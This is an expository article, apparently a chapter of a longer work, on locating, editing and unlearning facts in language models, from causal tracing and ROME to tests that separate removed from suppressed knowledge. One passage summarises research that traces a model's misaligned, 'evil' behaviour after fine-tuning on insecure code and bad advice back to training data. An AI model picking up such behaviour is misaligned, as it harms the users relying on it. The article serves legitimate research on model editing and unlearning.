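A language model processes a prompt in layers. It keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token, and each layer adds two contributions to that state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. For Oda's birthplace, it would take three kinds of run:

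1. In the clean run, the model reads "Oda Brekkhus was born in". A program records every hidden state and the probability of "Bergen".
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Oda Brekkhus" before they reach the first layer. The model loses most of the information about who the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Bergen" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program puts back the clean state of one token at one layer and lets the rest of the computation continue.

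The importance of that state is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer, one state restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Bergen" is 60% in the clean run and 4% in the corrupted run. If restoring the state at the end of "Brekkhus" in layer 15 raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 31 percentage points. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states can bring the answer back.

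Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs, which recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

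Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting one association with ROME

Their editing method, ROME, tests this idea by changing one MLP. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key, which represents the subject, into a value, which holds facts about it. To make the model output Oslo as Oda's birthplace, ROME needs a key k\* for Oda and a value v\* that produces this output.

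ROME gets k\* by running the model on Oda's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the inputs to W. It finds v\* by gradient descent, looking for an output that makes "Oslo" likely while keeping the predictions for "Oda Brekkhus is a" nearly the same. The edit is then a single calculation:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, records which keys are common in ordinary text. Of all the weight changes that map k\* to v\*, this update disturbs the values for other keys least, measured by squared error. C⁻¹ has much the same role as the inverse Hessian in an influence function, because it directs the change towards combinations of inputs that are rare in other text.

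A matrix with two inputs and one output shows the effect. Suppose W is (2, 1) and Oda's key is (1, 1), so Oda's current value is 3. The new value should be 5. Two other subjects have the keys (3, 0) and (0, 1), with values 6 and 1. Adding 1 to both weights would give Oda the right value but change the others to 9 and 2. ROME changes W to (2.2, 2.8), which also gives Oda a value of 5 but changes the others to 6.6 and 2.8. The total squared error on the other two subjects is 3.6 with ROME, compared with 10 when both weights increase by 1.

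Meng and colleagues tried to insert 2,000 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In the table, the first two columns show the share of prompts for which the new answer became more likely than the old one. The third shows the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remained more likely than the false one.

| Method | Same prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects unaffected |
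|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Of these methods, only ROME made edits that carried over to new wording without spoiling answers about other subjects. However, it replaces the old answer with a new one, so the developer has to choose what the model will say about Oda. Its edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement starting from Seattle need separate edits, so a model might still name Oda when someone asks for engineers born in Bergen. They intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and did not propose it for large-scale use.

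### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result at the same layer.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well ROME's edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with strong tracing results there.

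One reason for caution about this result is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation in the scores for tracing to explain. But the result also held when they scored the edits on reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they used fine-tuning instead of ROME. They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the right answer without supplying a new one. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

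Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited layer held the fact. This undermines a common test of localisation methods, which is to change the parts they identify and see whether the answer changes.

Later research extended the criticism to unlearning. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues (2025) showing that targeting the parameters that localisation methods select is not what makes unlearning succeed. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses evidence about where a model stores knowledge as only one input in choosing which weights to update, and lets that choice change during unlearning.

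Some new methods still rely on causal tracing. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose a group of neighbouring layers, then trains the MLPs there to move the hidden states for unwanted knowledge away from their original values. To protect everything else, it removes most of the component of each update that would affect inputs from retained text. The paper reports almost complete removal of the target knowledge, with general usefulness falling by 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the tracing step contributed.

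### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Causal tracing measures only how a component affects the final answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the method therefore favours components that turn a fact into an output over those that retrieve it. Editing the output components may stop the model from revealing the fact when asked one way, but not when asked another.

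They looked for the retrieval layers in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the hidden states at each layer. They selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, because the model adds the sport to its representation of the athlete there. More varied facts don't give a probe a short list of answers to choose from, so for these they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then selected the MLPs that contribute most to it through those components.

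Guo, Syed and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected parts to make the model give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared this with fine-tuning the whole model and with editing parts selected by causal tracing, using the same number of trainable parameters for the causal tracing comparison.

The methods differed most when the questions changed form. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the retrieval layers gave the new answer more often than models edited with the other methods, by more than 40 percentage points. After edits based on causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the lost knowledge about the other half, compared with about 20% for models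 edited at the retrieval layers.

These results suggest that localisation can help if it identifies the right stage of the computation, which Hase and colleagues did not test. The retrieval edits also had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts. But the strongest evidence comes from a task with only three possible sports, and finding the layers took manual analysis. For the varied facts, retraining recovered almost nothing with any method, so that test couldn't show an advantage for the retrieval layers. The retrieval layers are also used for many facts, so the method still needs to train on other facts to keep an edit for one athlete from affecting the rest.

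### Finding the neurons behind a memorised passage

Researchers don't know where an ordinary model stores a given passage, so they can't directly check whether a localisation method has found the right place. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by choosing the place themselves. They used models trained on older text and 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the neurons in the MLPs at random and trained only the weights attached to those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons.

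The two best methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from research on making models smaller. They learn a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still recite the sentence. The others include integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, and a ranking by the size of each neuron's contribution. The table shows what share of the chosen neurons each method found in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, when the sentence was stored in 1% of the neurons.

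| Method | Found in its top 1% | Found in its top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 76.4% |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 66.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 27.2% |
| Size of contribution | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The second benchmark used passages that the models had memorised in pretraining, 505 for each of two Pythia models. Chang, Thomason and Jia switched off the neurons that each method selected and checked what the model forgot. They avoided gradient-based edits because Hase and colleagues had shown that such edits can work even in parts of a model that don't store the information being edited. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in the larger Pythia model made it forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage, on average.

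However, the model also forgot parts of other memorised passages. No method could erase one passage without affecting others, which means that the neurons these methods found help to recite many passages. Someone who wanted to remove one page of private details could not rely on any of them to leave other pages intact.

### BalancedSubnet

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) searched for individual weights to remove instead of whole neurons. Their method, BalancedSubnet, learns a mask that selects a small group of weights the model needs to recite the memorised passages. An extra term in the loss discourages the selection of weights that also matter for other text. The method then sets the selected weights to zero.

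One study compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation, mostly on very small models with planted passages. Some passages were ordinary text with random errors, and others contained a trigger followed by a single repeated token. The table gives results for a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token in ordinary text, so lower is better. Subnet is the same method without the extra term.

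| Method | Passages with errors still recited | Perplexity | Passages with triggers still recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100.0% | 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.0% | 69.9 | 100.0% | 63.0 |
| Subnet | 0.0% | 60.4 | 96.8% | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.0% | 57.2 | 0.0% | 71.9 |
| Further training on corrected text | 0.0% | 51.8 | 0.0% | 57.9 |

BalancedSubnet removed every planted passage, with almost no damage to the model in the first case and moderate damage in the second. Further training on the corrected passages and the rest of the data gave better models but took about an hour, compared with 93 seconds and 15 minutes for BalancedSubnet. That difference would matter much more for a large model.

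BalancedSubnet needs a list of the memorised passages, but not the documents they came from. Someone could collect the passages by prompting the model and comparing its output with a known text. This works better for songs and books than for facts, because a fact such as a person's birthplace has no fixed wording.

### Testing localisation on personal details

LACUNA applies the idea of choosing the location in advance to unlearning personal details. Boglioni and colleagues randomly selected the profiles of 1,200 invented people from PANORAMA, a collection of synthetic personal data, and divided them into six groups. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and text about that group could change only those weights. Ordinary text could change any weight. The unlearning tests cover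 four personal details, including birth city.

Boglioni and colleagues put three groups of people in the forget set and three in the retain set, so they could check whether an unlearning method changed the weights that held the forget set's details. The leading methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they spread their changes over the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient method should change, it removed the details thoroughly and resisted the same attacks better than the leading methods did.

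This is the best evidence that accurate localisation would be useful, since the simple method differed from ordinary unlearning mainly in targeting the right weights. It doesn't show that accurate localisation is possible in an ordinary model, because LACUNA's training rule forces the details of different groups into separate weights, and nothing in normal training does this. An ordinary model may have no set of weights that holds Oda's birthplace and little else.

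Other evidence suggests that different pieces of knowledge share parameters in ordinary models. *GRAIL* (2025) identified the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients on knowledge to be forgotten and the 10% with the largest gradients on knowledge to be kept. Within a single subject area, such as privacy or copyright, the two groups overlapped by up to 61%. Editing whole layers can't separate knowledge that overlaps this much, so GRAIL selects individual parameters.

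*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the effect of this mixing directly by changing only the model and keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models that represented different knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep. The damage from unlearning therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and a better search for the right weights can't fully make up for that.

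### Removing memorised text by its curvature

BalancedSubnet and the methods in LACUNA need examples of what to forget. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead used the curvature of the loss to look for weights that hold memorised text in general.

The loss on a memorised passage tends to have high curvature in a few directions, because a small change to certain weights makes the model stop reproducing its exact wording. These directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose the loss on one passage has a curvature of 50 in some direction and the loss on 999 others has none. The average curvature in that direction is 0.05. If the loss on all 1,000 passages has a curvature of 1 in another direction, the average there is 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to hold memorised text,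 and those with high average curvature are more likely to hold general abilities.

The method has three steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through the model, recording the inputs and output gradients of selected MLP matrices. These give the Kronecker-factored approximation to the curvature.
2. Rewrite each matrix as a sum of components, each of which combines one input direction with one output direction. The curvature of a component is the product of two numbers, one for each direction.
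3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to three late layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They compared it with BalancedSubnet on passages from the model's training data and on famous quotations. BalancedSubnet had been trained on similar passages from that data, but neither method had used the quotations.

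| Method | Training passages still recited | Quotations still recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest parts of the matrices removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature method removed far more text that nobody had listed. Curvature may not explain all of this, because a simpler edit that ignores it did about as well (last row). The gap between the two edits was larger in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simpler one. The curvature method needs no forget set, but Merullo and colleagues did use memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

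The edit harmed some abilities much more than others. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on tests of logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

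The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the most common types of fact, such as the largest city of a country, hardly changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The edit would probably remove Oda's birthplace, which only three pages support, along with a great many other people's birthplaces. Influence functions also give most weight to low-curvature directions, but they use a query to pick out one fact's share of them, while this edit deletes them for every fact.

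The edit therefore suits a developer who wants a model to recite less of its training data in general and can accept a loss of factual knowledge. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that it fully removes memories, and they expect further training to bring some of them back.

### How much computation localisation takes

Localisation is fairly quick. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) presents LOCUS, which compares the model's activations on 128 pairs of contrasting prompts to choose which parts to change. This step took about 14 minutes on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The complete method was about 34 times as fast as retraining all the parameters, which took 18.5 hours. Repeating the model's pretraining would take far longer than that, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much compute retraining from scratch would need.

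LOCUS is meant to remove whole capabilities, and the evidence that the removal lasts is modest. When an attacker fine-tuned the model on examples from the removed subject, LOCUS delayed the capability's return.

### Tracing a component back to training documents

None of these methods identifies the documents that taught the model a fact. Two recent methods try to link a model's internal parts to its training data by changing what an influence function measures.

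Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask which training examples produced a particular component. Let θᵤ be the parameters of that component and *f* a score for how well it does its job. The influence of training example z is

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇*f*

The method takes gradients and the Hessian only over θᵤ, which reduces computation, and approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC. A positive score means giving z more weight would strengthen the component.

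Chen and colleagues tested this on induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated sequences. If "Oda Brekkhus" appears in a text and "Oda" comes up again later, an induction head makes "Brekkhus" more likely. They computed scores for the stretch of training in which these heads form, in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They then repeated that stretch with up to 10% of the examples removed or duplicated.

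Removing the highest-scoring examples delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. These results are stronger evidence than most attribution studies provide, because they come from retraining. Many of the high-scoring examples were repetitive text such as XML data and LaTeX, a format for scientific documents.

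But the induction heads eventually reached similar strength whichever examples the researchers had removed or duplicated. In one test, the heads still grew noticeably stronger when training ignored a random 95% of the examples. Almost any large body of text can teach a model to continue repeated sequences, so success with induction heads is weak evidence that the method could trace a fact that depends on only three pages.

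Chen and colleagues did not test the method on single facts. They also applied it to OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but only inspected the top-ranked examples and did no retraining. To trace Oda's birthplace, the method would need a component that handles this fact specifically. The neurons that Chang, Thomason and Jia found were shared between many passages. Using a whole MLP would add little, because Grosse and colleagues had already restricted their influence calculations to the MLPs.

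### Tracing a concept back to training documents

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query instead. Ordinary influence functions start from one particular answer, so they often retrieve documents that merely share its wording. Kowal and colleagues start from a concept direction, a list of numbers v that represents an idea such as flattery inside the model. A probe can supply this direction, and so can a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into parts that people can often interpret. If *a*(x) is the activation at one layer when the model reads a prompt x, the score for training example z is

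influence(z) = ∇[v · *a*(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of the concept's strength.

Kowal and colleagues used fine-tuning datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken mathematics or objectionable opinions. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. For the concept of "evil" in a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the examples their method ranked highest reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

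The full method took about as long as an ordinary influence function, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster versions by leaving out parts of the formula. One compares the activations for the training response with those for the model's own response, and took 142 seconds. The other uses only the activations for the training response:

score(z) = v · *a*(z)

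This took 57 seconds and often did about as well as influence functions.

These experiments also did not include single facts, and the faster versions would be poorly suited to them. The last formula leaves out the prompt x, so with a direction for "born in Bergen" it would give the same ranking for Oda as for anyone else from the city. The full formula includes the prompt, so it could in principle favour pages that matter for Oda. It might even help with pages like the hospital newsletter, which support the fact in different words, but nobody has tested this.

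### Working without the documents

Localisation is most useful to someone who has the model's weights but not its training data. Causal tracing and ROME need only a prompt, the current answer and some ordinary text. A company that uses an open model could try to remove Oda's birthplace this way without knowing about the biography, the news story or the newsletter. Localisation can also show that a fact is still present when the model no longer states it, as the probes did for the athletes' sports.

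An edit of this kind changes one fact and leaves the other effects of the documents in place. After ROME replaces "Bergen", the model may still know from the news story which prize Oda won. A model retrained without the story might know neither fact. If Oda has asked for the removal of everything the model learned from that page, editing her birthplace doesn't meet her request, even if the edit changes exactly the right weights.

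The weights also don't record which page changed them. A model could retrieve the birthplace in the same way whether it learned it from the biography or the news story. Causal tracing can't even establish that the model read about Oda, because adding noise to her name also hides that the name is Norwegian. If the model were only guessing a large Norwegian city, the noise would make "Bergen" less likely, and restoring the state at the end of "Brekkhus" could make it likely again, just as it would for a learned fact. Testing the model on invented people with similar names would help distinguish a guess from a learned fact, but identifying the page would still require the training data.

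## How can a removed fact be told from a suppressed one?

Suppose a developer runs an unlearning algorithm, asks the model where Oda Brekkhus was born and gets no answer. The algorithm may have removed the birthplace from the weights, or it may only have made the model less likely to state it. Several tests can help tell these apart, and the stricter ones need access to the model's probabilities or weights. Each test should compare the model with one retrained without the documents that state her birthplace, because the retrained model might also guess Bergen from her name or infer it from other pages.

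### Why a model can hold a fact it doesn't state

Unlearning can leave a fact in a model but disrupt the sentence the model would use to state it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found this in models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. The models had largely stopped producing the usual wording of the answers. When the researchers supplied that wording, the models still gave the right name about 90% of the time. In Oda's case, a model might never write "Oda Brekkhus was born in" on its own but still complete it with "Bergen".

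Information can also stay inside a network without reaching its output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this in a small artificial network with units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose such a unit receives 3 when a forgotten item is present and 1 when it is absent, and suppression lowers both inputs by 5. They become −2 and −4, so the unit outputs zero either way, but the inputs still differ. The paper does not establish that unlearning in language models works like this.

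*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes using "unlearning" only for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the removed data. It would call other methods suppression, editing or alignment, because making an answer less likely or training a model to refuse does not guarantee that match.

### Rewording the question

The easiest test is to ask for the same fact in different words. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, measured how much this helps. They trained 30 models on facts about a tenth of the authors described in TOFU, in formats such as biographies and questions, and 30 others on similar text without those facts. They then checked how well various scores separated the two groups. A result of 1 means every model with the facts scored higher than every model without them, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

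A score based on word overlap with the correct answer reached 0.79, and 0.89 on paraphrased material. One problem with word overlap is that a model can match the ordinary words in an answer without knowing the fact. Dorna and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland, which found that rewording could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

### Comparing the right answer with wrong ones

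A model that refuses every version of a question may still consider the right answer more likely than the alternatives. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, introduced the truth ratio to detect this:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(right answer)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens in each answer, and the exponent stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers to each question, in the same form as the right one. It also paraphrased the right answer, because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually likely.

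Here is an example with invented values for Oda's birthplace, already adjusted for length.

| Model | "Bergen" | Average of five other cities | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Suppressed | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Retrained | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

Suppression has made all the answers ten times less likely, but Bergen is still more likely than the others by the same ratio as before. In the retrained model, Bergen is only slightly more likely than the others, as one would expect from a guess.

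Other papers define the ratio differently. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, put the right answer's probability in the numerator, so the original model would score 3 and anything above 1 counts as recall. Dorna and colleagues divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong ones, which gives 0.75. Ghosal and colleagues also use a retrained model to divide the facts found in only one article into two groups. They call a fact inferred if the retrained model can still predict it, and unique if the retrained model gets it wrong. Unlearning the article should remove only the unique facts.

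TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on all the questions in the forget set with those of a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value. A low p-value means the two models clearly differ. Researchers usually report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best score is 0 and the common threshold of 0.05 is about −1.3. When only 1% of the data had to be forgotten, none of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached that threshold. On larger forget sets, some models scored well but were no longer usable.

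Forget quality depends heavily on which wording of the right answer is used to compute it, and testing only paraphrases can miss verbatim memorisation. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality computed with paraphrased answers improved from −20.73 to −5.03, which still fails the test but looks like a lot of progress. Yet in the examples they give, the model repeated the original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they computed the score with the original answers instead, it was −31.05.

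Cho and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference answers. They sample 100 answers per question from the retrained model R and from the unlearned model U, and compute how likely each model finds them:

FADE = average of log(P_R / P_U) over R's answers + average of log(P_U / P_R) over U's answers

Identical models score 0, and two retrained models differ slightly because training involves chance. On TOFU, many unlearned models ended up further from the retrained model than the original was, even as their forget quality improved. The drawback is having to train the retrained model first.

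### Looking for traces in the activations

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that recovered athletes' sports from edited models, can check for a fact even when the model doesn't state it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit stopped a model from producing a planted secret, but a probe on the model's activations still detected the secret with a perfect score of 1.000.

A planted secret is a good test case because the model can't infer it from anything else. A probe for Oda's birthplace might succeed only because her name is Norwegian, in which case it would also succeed on a retrained model. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. When Dorna and colleagues tried to read answers from the inner layers of their models, the scores were low throughout and showed no clear pattern.

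### Storing the weights less precisely

Developers often round a model's weights so that it takes up less memory, which is called quantisation. With N bits per weight, a simple version is

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight / Δ), where Δ = largest weight in the group / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8 and N is 4, then Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.340 to 0.338. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. According to *QUAIL* (2026), when this happens to a large share of the weights, the unlearned model and the original are nearly the same after rounding, and the forgotten knowledge returns. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so knowledge that returns this way must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

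Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested gradient ascent and NPO on the news articles and Harry Potter books in MUSE. With methods that also protected the model's other abilities, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. In one test on the books, the figure rose from 13% to 89%. These percentages are relative to the original model. A model retrained without the targeted texts might also answer some of the questions, so the rise is better evidence of suppression than the 21%.

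The recovery happens because unlearning usually changes the weights very little. MUSE used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate used to originally train Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues reduced the recovery by using a higher rate on only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, but the results were very sensitive to the settings.

Newer methods often do better. Fang and colleagues rounded models unlearned with KUDA to 8 and 4 bits and found no consistent recovery, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit verbatim memory scores of 5.79 out of 100 on MUSE's news and 0.87 on its books. Its factual knowledge scores were higher, at 28.80 and 25.48, but without a retrained model's scores for comparison, we can't tell how much of that is memory. Dorna and colleagues found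 that word-overlap scores rarely jumped after rounding to 4 bits, but the probability of the right answer was much less stable. Developers can run this test in minutes, so they have little reason to skip it, but passing it shows only that the changes were large enough to survive rounding.

### Training the model again

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly and checks whether the forgotten content returns faster than it would in a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the forget set and compared how much their scores rose:

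r = rise in the retrained model / rise in the unlearned model

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, r is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model had kept something that helped it relearn. Values above 1 count as 1. The test included only models that had kept most of their usefulness and appeared to have forgotten the facts. The result was 0.48 for word overlap and 0.43 for the truth ratio. The truth ratio had been the best of 12 scores at telling models with the facts from models without them, at 0.95, so a score can be good at detecting knowledge and still be a poor guide to how easily it will return.

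The choice of retraining data also affects the result. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the edited model recovered the secret after one training step on the secret itself, while the unedited model needed two. After 50 steps on other text from the same domain, however, the edited model's probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.3%. The edit could therefore survive ordinary further training, even though the secret had left traces. Guo, Syed and colleagues used an intermediate design, retraining models on half of the athletes and testing them on the other half. This is closer to a test of memory, because the retraining data doesn't contain the tested facts.

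Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show why quick relearning alone does not prove that a fact was suppressed rather than removed. They trained models on chess games but never on predicting the reply to a check. When they later included those replies in training, the most advanced models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed to reach the same level, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up period that contained none of the withheld replies. These models had already learned most of what they needed from the rest of the game, so they learned quickly without having any suppressed knowledge of the replies to recover.

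Marosi and Antal also tested a rule whose answers were scrambled moves, which was as hard for a new model to learn as the real replies. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real replies. General training therefore helps most with things that fit what a model already knows. Oda's birthplace is more like the scrambled rule, since nothing about Norway implies that she was born in Bergen. A retrained model should have less of a head start on her birthplace than on a chess skill, but it could still learn it quickly from text that states it. If a fact comes back in ten steps, that result is hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison.

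### What the benchmarks measure

Besides forget quality, TOFU measures how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general. *MUSE* uses real news and books, and its six criteria cover verbatim memory, factual knowledge, privacy, general usefulness, large requests and repeated requests. For privacy, it uses a membership inference attack and compares the attack's success, measured by a quantity called AUC, with its success on a retrained model:

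privacy leakage = (AUC for the unlearned model − AUC for the retrained model) / AUC for the retrained model

The best score is 0. A large negative score means the forgotten text is still familiar to the model. A large positive score means the text is less familiar to it than to a model that never saw it, which also reveals the deletion. Of eight methods tested in 2024, only one avoided severe leakage. Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE's two memory scores, unlike this one, are judged on a lower-is-better basis, without a comparison to the retrained model.

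Dorna and colleagues combined TOFU, MUSE and the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP in one toolkit with nine unlearning methods and 16 measures. The table shows some of their results on TOFU. A higher forgetting score means less knowledge remains, and a higher privacy score means membership attacks reveal less.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
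| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The model retrained without the data scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because some answers are easy to guess. Gradient difference scores three times as high but does worst on privacy, because it behaves very differently from the retrained model. SimNPO comes closest to the retrained model overall, but Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings.

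Models have repeatedly scored well on unlearning tests while the knowledge remained recoverable. Dorna and colleagues note that models that had passed MUSE's privacy test failed it after quantisation. In *DurableUn* (2026), gradient difference had the best forgetting score of seven methods on TOFU but was also the most fragile at 4 bits. That experiment simulated rounding on a small set of added weights, and the paper cautions that a model with those weights merged in behaves differently. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises the leading benchmarks more broadly for checking only one output channel, such as direct answers to questions, and counting unlearning as successful once nothing leaks there. *TRACE* (2026) showed that unlearning can itself cause a leak, because comparing a model's weights from before and after can reveal the deleted text.

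### When suppression is enough

Many requests concern only what a model outputs. A music publisher may want a chatbot to stop reciting a song but not mind if it still answers questions about who wrote the song or what it is about. Jha and colleagues designed CleanSlate around such requests. In one of their examples, a model that no longer recites the first Harry Potter book should still be able to answer that Harry sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs. Removing everything the model learned from the book would remove more than was requested. It might also fail to stop the recitation, because a model retrained without the book can still complete passages that appear in quotations and near-copies elsewhere in the training data.

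Suppression is easiest to defend on a hosted model, where users can send prompts but can't change the weights or inspect the activations. The company can also filter prompts and outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, calls suppression a more pragmatic alternative because complete removal is hard to scale and to guarantee, and can harm the model's usefulness. The company should test such a service with reworded questions and deliberate attempts to extract the text, using the version that users reach, such as a 4-bit model if it serves one. It would learn little from a relearning test about what a user could get from a prompt.

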